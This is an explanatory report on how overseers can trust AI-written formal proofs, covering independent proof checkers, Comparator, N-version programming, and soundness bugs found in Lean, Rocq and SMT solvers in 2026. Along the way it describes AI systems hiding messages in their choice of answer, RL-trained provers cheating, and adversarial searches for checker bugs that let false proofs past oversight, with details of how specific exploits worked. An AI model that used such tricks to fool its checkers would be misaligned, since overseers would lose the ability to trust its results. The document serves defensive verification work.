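He also argues that only a "trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent, because people can ask a tool which action would be best, feed the answer to a robot, and repeat. This is a serious problem for plans that rely on nobody building agents, but it matters less for a proof checker. Putting a checker in a loop with a model creates a search for proofs that may well behave like an agent, but the checker still accepts only the proofs it would have accepted before.

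An AI system might also hide a message in a correct answer. If 1,024 timetables all meet the specification, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information to an accomplice. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI propose demanding a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or withhold it, so it can send only one bit. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, so these defenders also suggest limiting how many acceptable answers the system can choose from.

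Finally, the person relying on a proof has to know that it describes the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the system that it proved safe. A cryptographic signature can tie a proof to one specific version of a program, but the user then has to trust the hardware that reports which version is running, and somebody has to inspect that hardware for tampering.

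## The case for many independent checks

Supporters of independent checking acknowledge that no single checker, compiler or processor will ever be beyond doubt, so they prefer to run several checkers that are unlikely to share a mistake and accept a proof only if it passes all of them.

Proof assistants make independent checks fairly easy. Lean can export a finished proof as a text file that lists every definition and step, and anyone can write a program to check that file from scratch. The program can use a different language, run on a different kind of computer, and doesn't need any of the official kernel's code.

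The Lean Kernel Arena, launched in January 2026, runs such checkers on a shared set of test files. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, counted five checkers that February, three of them complete. By late November, the Arena's site listed 36 entries, including variants of the same program. They are written in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. There are 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

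Eleven entries, including the official kernel, gave the right answer on all 247 scored tests. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The rest wrongly rejected some valid proofs or declined some tests, which does much less harm. Rechecking also takes little processor time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to recheck Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest entry takes 63 seconds.

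Shared tests also help programmers improve their checkers. On launch day, a test showed that nanoda, an independent checker, skipped a check that the official kernel makes. Nobody could have used the omission to prove something false, and nanoda's author added the check the same day.

### Checking that it is the right proof

A kernel decides whether a proof is valid, but an overseer also needs to know whether the AI system has proved the theorem it was given. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) asked for an official tool that would confirm both. He worried that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning could find tricks that fool Lean's existing tools and learn to repeat those tricks.

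Lean's *Comparator* now does this job. The overseer writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The AI system returns a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof. Comparator processes the solution inside a sandbox and exports it, then checks that the statement and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the proof uses only axioms the overseer permits, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The overseer can also require nanoda to accept the proof.

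Comparator's documentation lists what the user still has to trust, including the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and the kernel. If the user turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. When a challenge leaves a definition for the AI system to fill in, the documentation requires a further verifier, possibly a person, to look at the answer.

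### What a second checker is worth

If both checkers must accept a proof, one sound checker is enough to stop every false theorem, and nobody has to know which one is sound. This is the best argument for using several checkers. But the pair also rejects any correct proof that either checker rejects. Lean4Lean, for example, wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid proofs.

If neither checker is perfect, the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a particular bad proof is

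$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that one bad proof in a hundred is hard to judge, perhaps because it uses a complicated part of the logic. Each checker wrongly accepts a tenth of the hard ones and none of the others, so each still accepts one bad proof in a thousand overall. But a hundredth of the hard ones get past both checkers. That is one bad proof in 10,000, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying the two checkers' individual rates. This happens even though neither programmer copied the other's work.

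The Arena's results show this kind of overlap, with six entries accepting the same invalid proof. If the nine imperfect entries' 29 wrong acceptances had fallen at random across the 97 invalid tests, the chance of six falling on the same test would have been below one in 100,000. Judging by their names, four of the six entries are two pairs of related programs, which probably explains part of the overlap.

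Complete checkers can also share a mistake. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Programmers who write Lean checkers are prone to making the same mistakes because they have little to go on except the official kernel. Breitner calls the specification for external checkers unclear and asks whether it is just whatever that kernel does. If so, someone who copies the kernel's behaviour faithfully may copy its bugs.

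The figure of one in a million describes bad proofs that turn up by accident, but a hostile prover can keep submitting them. An AI system that submitted a million bad proofs at random would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both checkers, even if the checkers' errors were independent. A system that learned from each rejection could do better, and it would need only one success. Adding a third checker helps if it rejects bad proofs that the first two accept, so a checker built on different methods helps more than a close copy.

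### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had the same hope long before anyone applied the idea to proof checkers. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a component called a voter compares the outputs. The Swedish railways used two such programs around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the programs disagreed.

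Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

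Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

A second program helped considerably, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. On average, one program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Counting only the tests where both failed therefore cut the failures by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been about 1,900.

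About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders relative to the point they were measuring from. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification.

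The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with others, which suggests that the faults weren't only beginners' mistakes by students. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

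Testing alone can't show that checkers are independent enough to justify claiming a tiny joint failure rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about software on which lives depend. Even if the 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's tests were a random sample of bad proofs, a checker that rejected all of them could still wrongly accept up to about 3% of bad proofs, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming that the checkers all accept the same bad proof only one time in a million would take millions of tests.

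Cost used to be the other obstacle, since N versions take about N times the work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with them. But if one model writes all the versions, they may reflect the same misunderstandings, as the students' versions did.

### Compilers that would have to conspire

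The assumption that checks fail independently is easier to defend for sabotage than for honest mistakes. Diverse double-compiling uses an unrelated compiler to look for a hidden backdoor like Thompson's. Two programmers may easily misunderstand the same piece of geometry, but a backdoor in one compiler will be in the other only if somebody put it there.

Wheeler stresses in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that an attacker would have to subvert every compiler used in the test. The defender can choose those compilers after the attack, or write one for the purpose. The second compiler can be slow and full of unrelated bugs, as long as nothing in it affects the comparison. He formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions, and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that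 he had deliberately corrupted.

After a successful test, people still have to read the compiler's source code, because a harmful feature written there openly would pass. The test also depends on how much the compilers used in it differ. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building other software from scratch, got identical results on three versions of Linux. But all three builds used different versions of the same compiler, GCC, and shared other components, so Wheeler thinks they added only limited confidence. The developers later added a different compiler and got the same result.

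### A bet on expert attention

People can also check a proof after the programs have accepted it. In 2026 Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, made a $256 charity bet on how well this works. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in what the theorem states.

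Max expects companies to train models heavily on theorem proving, because a program can mark the answers. He says reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He has also learned from his work in security that nobody can guarantee a system is secure. He therefore expects some of the cheating to get past human reviewers.

Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that people will find more bugs in Lean. But he thinks a false proof that survives one kind of inspection will usually look wrong under another. Lean's users can examine the source, the exported proof and most of the steps in between, and can write new inspection tools when they become suspicious. An exported file is safe to study because it contains no executable code. He also argues that Lean has a limited number of places to hide something, and that the community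 collectively understands nearly all of them. He is less confident about very long proofs and about errors in the trusted statement.

The bet still appears to be open in early December 2026. They made it after the false Collatz disproof of July, so its year will not end before late July 2027. That disproof would not have won Max the bet anyway, because anyone who reviewed it could find the cheat.

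Thomas seems to have the stronger argument when a theorem is famous and experts are eager to examine it. Few AI-written proofs will get that much attention, though. Even if he is right, a mistake might take a day to find. Mathematicians lose little from that delay, but it may be too long for an overseer who releases an AI-written program as soon as Comparator accepts its proof.

### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

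Aviation regulators already have a way of deciding how much evidence a tool needs. DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools used to build and check aircraft software, has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. A tool's level depends on what an error in the tool could cause and on how critical the aircraft software is, from level A, the most critical, down to D. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets out the levels.

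| What an error in the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, where developers have dropped or reduced other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the difference between the last two rows. Aviation relies on several checks to catch errors, and a developer who drops one because of a tool needs more confidence in that tool. For level A or B software, the developer must then document everything the tool does and verify that it works as described. A developer who can't supply this evidence may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can't use it to justify dropping the other checks.

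By the same reasoning, an overseer who stops reading AI-written code because a proof checker has accepted its proof should demand more evidence about the checker than a mathematician needs when colleagues will still read the argument. The overseer may need even more evidence than aviation standards require, because DO-330's criteria cover a tool's errors but do not account for a supplier who searches for them.

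Developers can also avoid qualifying a complicated tool by checking its output. According to Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, a tool needs qualification when developers rely on its output without verifying it. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues applied this to Kind 2, a model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviours for violations of a requirement. They showed that a separate, qualified proof checker could verify proof certificates from Kind 2, so that Kind 2 itself would not need to be qualified.

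## Soundness bugs found in proof assistants

Kind 2 can avoid qualification only if the separate proof checker checks its certificates correctly, and proof checkers have sometimes been wrong. Their developers have published many of these errors. For years, the published cases suggested that a small kernel was about as dependable as software can be. In 2026, people began using AI systems to search for soundness bugs and found quite a few.

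The harm a bug can do depends partly on where it is. If the kernel is wrong, nothing else in the system prevents a false theorem from reaching the user. The runtime, which manages memory and executes compiled code, can fail even when the kernel is correct. The front end, which turns what people type into statements for the kernel, can mislead them about what the kernel has proved.

### The record before AI searches

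The developers of Rocq, called Coq until 2025, have kept an unusually careful list of critical bugs that covers every stable release since version 8.0. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020), which describes a verified checker for Coq's logic, puts the average at one critical bug a year.

One entry in Coq's bug list concerns modules, which let users package definitions for reuse. Coq failed to record some of the constraints on universes, the levels that stop a type from containing itself. Without such levels, a version of Russell's paradox makes the logic inconsistent. The bug was in releases from 8.3 to the end of the 8.4 series, about five years, before Maxime Dénès found it and developers fixed it in autumn 2015. Georgi Guninski found another bug in version 8.2. Developers fixed it in newer versions in September 2010 but not in 8.2 until July 2011. The list gives the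 risk of both bugs as a question mark and doesn't record whether anyone's work had relied on them.

Reports of soundness bugs in Coq were one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4's kernel does more work. For example, Lean defines the number 1,000,000 as a million steps up from zero, and counting that far would be slow, so the kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic instead. In 2022, an error in that arithmetic made it possible to prove a false statement.

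Provers in the LCF family generally have smaller kernels, but they have had errors too. When Matthias Schmalz asked about this on the Isabelle mailing list in 2012, Mark Adams, who wrote the prover HOL Zero, replied that most, perhaps all, HOL systems had got operations such as substitution wrong at some stage. Substitution is easy to get wrong. For example, "some number y differs from x" is true for any number x, but carelessly replacing x with y gives "some number y differs from y", which is false. Adams added that he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML, its underlying programming language, and leave no trace.

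Isabelle had a subtler bug in its check for circular definitions. The check rejected constants that were defined in terms of each other, but it did not detect cycles that passed through a type definition. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that such a cycle could be used to prove False, and the 2016 release fixed the bug.

Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's creator, has also described a problem with its user interface. To save time, Isabelle processes later proofs while an earlier one is stuck, assuming that the earlier one will succeed. One student unknowingly handed in work that was almost entirely wrong because it relied on a stuck proof. Commenters in a Hacker News thread started by RebelPotato pointed out that running the file from the command line would have exposed the mistake. The kernel worked correctly, but this is the only case here in which someone's finished work depended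 on the error.

Paulson's examples of soundness bugs date back to LCF and include PVS, a prover without a small kernel. In PVS, an error in any of several large decision procedures can produce a false theorem.

Very simple verifiers can also have bugs. A Metamath verifier does little more than replace symbols and compare strings, but LegionMammal978, another commenter in that discussion, found soundness bugs in a couple of the major ones. He attributed this to how few people use Metamath and how few of those read the verifiers' code closely.

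In 2012, Paulson thought soundness bugs mattered little in practice. He told Schmalz that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by one, although he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams agreed that those were bigger worries. But he expected that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors and that some contractors would exploit soundness bugs to get paid, so he thought developers should prepare for this. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has much the same incentive as those contractors.

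### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq), two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Coq's old average was about one soundness bug a year, so if each of the seven proofs came from a different bug, the model found about as many as would previously have been found in seven years.

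Ranking the systems by these numbers would be a mistake. The number of proofs of False can differ from the number of bugs, because one bug can yield several proofs and one proof can require two bugs. Rocq's kernel also implements more features, including a module system with its own typing rules. Rocq's developers publish test files for past bugs, which give a model many hints about where to look.

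LegionMammal978 objects more generally to comparing bug rates. Some bugs appear when a user does something unusual, so whether they are found depends on which features people use. Others appear only when someone searches the code for holes, which depends on how many people look and how readable the code is. A short list of known bugs can therefore mean either that the system has few bugs or that few people have read its code.

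The zero for Lean was the most misleading figure. The kernel bug behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was almost certainly there in March, because Lean4Lean has the same bug in code that Carneiro had ported from the official kernel.

In August several Rocq bugs received CVE numbers, which security teams use to track vulnerabilities. One was in the kernel's termination checker. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if the function is sure to finish, because one that never finishes could define a number equal to its own successor, and *n* = *n* + 1 implies 0 = 1. According to Red Hat, when a group of functions called one another, the kernel checked only the calls that a function made to itself. The error was introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a different termination bug that was still present in 9.2.0, with a proposed fix that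 had not yet been merged.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a failure in Rocq to enforce universe constraints, which had no fix in August. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora opened its own report on 24 August and closed it on 6 October with Rocq 9.3.0.

Rocq users normally audit a proof with the Print Assumptions command, which lists the axioms that the proof relies on. For the universe bug and the termination bug that Red Hat describes, the command reports no assumptions, so the false proof looks valid. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a bug in the command itself, which can fail to report that an imported module switched off universe checking. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file. The Rocq project lists this bug as known and unfixed, with a moderate risk for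 people who don't run coqchk.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to check that certain definitions contained no undefined variables. Version 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker would have to run a program in the same process as the kernel to exploit the bug. Attackers in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug could not make Comparator accept one.

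The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

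Kumar knew it was false. He had proved the soundness of HOL Light's kernel, including its rules for definitions, with Arthan and other colleagues in *HOL with Definitions*, and he is a co-author of Candle. Max, one of the two people betting on how long a false Lean proof could survive expert review, says in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* that Kumar published the disproof "cheekily" as part of launching a company that uses Candle. No one has reported a result that relied on the bug.

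The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because its definition puts trees inside another type, the list. The kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a list that can only hold trees.

Some types also take phantom parameters, which are part of the type's name but play no role in its data. These parameters disappeared when the kernel generated the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expressions a user had supplied for them. An ill-formed expression could lead to a proof of False. Lean's front end does check these parameters, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. A user had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

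Nanoda did check the place that Lean skipped, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It lacked a check on expressions that pick one field out of a record, so it missed that the disproof was ill-formed in that place.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

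Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

De Moura argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, although users have to keep both programs up to date. He is right, but Lean's bug made the second one unusually easy to exploit. Lean ignored whatever was in the phantom position, so an attacker could fill it with anything the other checker wrongly accepted. Lean's developers acknowledge this in the release notes. Two checkers normally fail together only if they wrongly accept the same step, but with a bug like this one, an attacker could pair Lean's error with almost any error in the second checker that fits into the unchecked position.

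Lean4Lean would probably not have helped, since it contained the same bug, copied from Lean. Someone who ran all three checkers that week, with the old version of nanoda, might have seen all three accept the disproof.

### Three more reports from OpenAI

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers searched the kernel for related problems. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list a dozen changes, five of which fix definite soundness bugs. The five include Hulin's bug and the one Kumar exploited. Two of the five could let a false proof pass Comparator if it used only the official kernel.

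Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False in Lean, which the company's internal models had found. Two of the errors were in the kernel and one was in the runtime. The fixes came out on 21 August in Lean 4.33.1 and are also in September's 4.34.0.

One kernel error involved the test for whether two expressions are equal by computation. The test never confirms a false equality, but it can miss a true one. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel kept confirmed equalities in groups, and once A, B and C were in the same group, it also accepted that A equals C. The result of a test could therefore depend on which tests the kernel had already run. Although A does equal C, this dependence allowed an OpenAI agent to construct inputs that made the kernel build two inconsistent parts of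 one definition, which was enough to derive False.

The other kernel error was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to block the extraction of data from proofs. Otherwise, if one proof of a statement contained 0 and another contained 1, extracting them would make 0 equal to 1. When the test failed to determine an expression's kind, it returned "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the expression, so the safeguard did not apply.

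The error in Lean's runtime was in how it counts references to objects. The runtime frees an object's memory when no references are left, but the 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using.

All three bugs need a deliberately constructed input. The Lean project says the bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only compile their own work. An overseer of AI-written proofs is in the first group.

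Other checkers would have caught some of these bugs and missed others.

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Did not share the bug, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof because of a bug of its own | Has the same bug |
| Equality answers that could change | Rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits | Unknown |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably rejects it |
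| Reference counter overflow | Unaffected | Probably exposed, because it is written in Lean and uses the same runtime |

The faulty test for propositions is the clearest evidence against the claim that another kernel catches every bug. A single false proof passed both Lean and nanoda, so an attacker did not have to combine two unrelated errors or rely on an outdated program. Still, for each of these bugs so far, at least one up-to-date checker probably rejects the bad proof, though an overseer would have to run all the checkers to benefit from this.

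### Errors outside the kernel

A few of the reports that attracted attention in 2026 involved no error in the kernel's rules. On 4 January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean. The proof gave the kernel a malformed number that no legitimate Lean program could have built, and the kernel's fast arithmetic returned contradictory answers about it. lean4checker and another tool, SafeVerify, accepted the proof. Comparator rejected it because it first writes the proof out as text, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one.

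Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, replied that the kernel assumes its data are well formed and that making it check everything in memory is not feasible. He described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users and said that separate checkers exist for everyone else. About five and a half hours after Hanson's post, SafeVerify's developer released a fix that covered the case. Hanson thought someone could in principle have used the trick to claim bounties on a website that pays for proofs, but the site was using play money.

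Soundness bugs can also enter through compiled code. Lean can settle some questions by compiling and running a program, which is much faster than having the kernel do the computation, but the user then has to trust the compiler. Carneiro (2023) showed in *soundness bug* that a compiled result could enter a proof without appearing in Lean's list of the axioms used. His example used a function with random output, so the same expression could come out true one time and false the next.

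By September 2026 that list was more useful. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For extremely large positions, its logical definition gave an empty string but the compiled version gave the original string, so Lean could prove that the two strings were equal. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch between the two versions within five days. Anyone who printed the axioms behind the "proof" would have seen an extra one showing that it relied on compiled code. An overseer can reject such proofs automatically, as Comparator does when that axiom isn't on the permitted list.

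The libraries Lean depends on can also have bugs. Until August, Lean's portable Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Bugs in old versions could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime found by Gopinathan, who also reported the Collatz bug.

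### How much belongs in the kernel

In Machine Logic, Paulson responded to the Collatz case by asking why Lean's kernel handles such complicated definitions. He said he was not gloating, and that for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug" would turn up in Isabelle the next day. But Isabelle and the HOL provers build inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from simpler principles, so a mistake in the code that constructs a tree type produces an error message instead of a false theorem.

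Lean's history gives this argument some support. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. Lean 4 moved that work into the kernel, where the Collatz bug later appeared. The comparison is imperfect because the AI models of 2026 never searched Lean 3 for bugs, but this bug could not have produced a false theorem under the older design.

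People who favour larger kernels mostly want speed and compact proofs. If the kernel can compute, it can run a long calculation itself, and the written-out proof doesn't have to record every step. HOL Light must justify each step of a calculation separately, but it normally discards the steps afterwards. Many users of Lean and Rocq also write programs in the same language as their proofs and want their recursive functions to run.

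Paulson's alternative therefore has a drawback for an overseer of AI systems, who may want to give those steps to a second checker. The Collatz case shows the risk of a complicated kernel, and the nanoda rejections in August show the benefit of being able to check a proof with another program.

Work under way might provide both. Breitner's lean-inductive-models checks Lean's inductive types by translating them into simpler forms, and it caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. Thomas, the other party to the bet, suggests validating such translations with a verified kernel for a simpler logic. Lean could then keep its fast, complicated kernel for everyday use and rely on a much simpler one for the final check on proofs from untrusted sources.

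### What a bug count can show

The number of soundness bugs fixed in Lean in 2026 does not by itself show whether few or many remain, because it depends on how hard people looked. Nobody reported a kernel bug in Lean 3 over several years, and Stérin's search found none in Lean 4's official kernel. The later searches found several within about two months.

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation works for bugs if two separate searches examine the same program. If the first search finds $n_1$ bugs, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ bugs are in both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

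$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one search finds 6 bugs, the other finds 5, and 3 of the bugs are found by both. The estimated total is 10. The two searches have found 8 different bugs, so about 2 remain. If they have no bugs in common, the formula gives no finite estimate, and there may be many more to find.

The published reports can't provide these numbers for Lean, because its developers repaired each bug quickly and later searches could not find it again. Somebody would have to run several searches on one frozen version and compare the results. Even then the estimate would probably be too low, because bugs that are hard for one AI model to find tend to be hard for another, and the searches would miss the same ones. Chen and Kumar may have found the nanoda bug separately, but only if Kumar's model had not seen Chen's report.

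If the models that found the August bugs searched the current kernel again and found nothing, users could reasonably conclude that few bugs of that difficulty remain. A stronger model might find others, as happened between March and August. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI checked its October catalogue of proofs with a version of Lean released after the September fixes, but that no certificate shows this version is sound. Anyone who discovers another bug can at least recheck the stored proofs with a repaired kernel to see which ones depended on the bug.

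## Soundness bugs found in solvers, program verifiers and network verifiers

Much practical verification relies on automatic tools that, unlike proof assistants, have no kernel for people to examine. A mistake almost anywhere in such a tool can produce a false result. Many of these tools depend on an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical formulas.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that amounts to a program writing two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts where the first ends and may take up to 800 − *u* bytes. To check that the program never writes past the end of the buffer, a verifier asks the solver for a value of *u* that would make it do so:

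$$0 \le u \le 800 \quad\text{and}\quad u + (800 - u) > 800$$

No such value exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the verifier reports that the program is safe. If the programmer forgets the subtraction and lets the second record take 800 bytes, the condition becomes *u* + 800 > 800. The correct result is then "satisfiable", with *u* = 1 as an example of an overflow.

A buggy solver might answer "unsatisfiable" to that question too. The verifier would then certify a program that can overwrite other data, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake. Wrong values are much easier to catch, because they can be substituted into the formula. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), AI agents looked for better solver settings, and 6,661 runs returned values that did not satisfy the formula. An automatic check caught these errors and stopped the agents from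 adopting a setting for any group of problems where that setting had caused an error.

### Testing a solver without knowing the answer

Testers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running the solver on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Nobody can work out the right answers by hand, so testers need another way to recognise wrong ones.

They can compare two solvers. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, describe OpFuzz, a tool of no more than 212 lines that swaps operators in existing formulas, such as × for ÷. It then gives the result to Z3, Microsoft's widely used solver, and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Two swaps produced this formula:

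$$\frac{2a}{a} = \frac{a}{a} = 1$$

Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for the formula. If *a* is not 0, then 2*a*/*a* is 2 and the formula is false. But the standard language for SMT solvers lets division by zero have any value, so *a* = 0 satisfies the formula if 0/0 is taken to be 1.

A comparison misses any error that both solvers make, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that such errors may be common. Other testers therefore build formulas whose answers they already know. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from verification to fuzzing, explains a method called semantic fusion. It might start with two formulas that are easy to satisfy: "x > 0 and x > 1", and "y < 0 and y < 1". The tester defines z as x + y, then replaces one x with z − y and one y with z − x:

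$$x > 0, \quad z - y > 1, \quad z - x < 0, \quad y < 1$$

The new formula is harder to solve, but any values that satisfied the old formulas also satisfy it, such as x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1. If a solver answers "unsatisfiable", the tester therefore knows it is wrong without needing a second solver.

These methods found bugs quickly. Before the fuzzing campaigns, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 in over three years, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 in over eight. OpFuzz found 184 in the two solvers in one year. Z3's developers were preparing a new arithmetic solver and asked the team behind another fuzzer, STORM, to test it, according to *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020). *Once4All* (2025) used GPT-4 to write programs that generate formulas, and tested solvers on about ten million of those formulas.

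| Campaign | Soundness bugs in Z3 | Soundness bugs in CVC4 or cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion, 2020 | 25 | 5 |
| STORM, 2020 | 21 | 0 |
| OpFuzz, 2019–2020 | 157 | 27 |
| Once4All, 2025 | 3 | 1 |

The counts include both wrong "satisfiable" and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, although only a wrong "unsatisfiable" makes an unsafe program look safe. The drop from 184 to 4 is encouraging but doesn't show that the solvers are nearly free of bugs. Most of the bugs that Once4All found were only in development versions, so programmers are still adding new ones, and three had been in Z3 for over six years. In a 24-hour trial, its tests also didn't run roughly half of the solvers' code.

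Philipp (November 2026) reported in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* another wrong "unsatisfiable" from Z3 in its default configuration. The formula asks for a set *B* that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions. The same tests exposed false "unsatisfiable" answers from three other solvers. Z3's maintainers closed all three of Philipp's reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

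### From source code to solver

A program verifier usually translates source code into an intermediate language, and then into questions for a solver. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, uses two intermediate languages before it reaches Z3. GPUVerify, which Donaldson helped build, checks programs for graphics processors. It translates them into a language called Boogie, whose own software then generates the questions for the solver. An error at any stage can produce a false result even if every other stage is correct.

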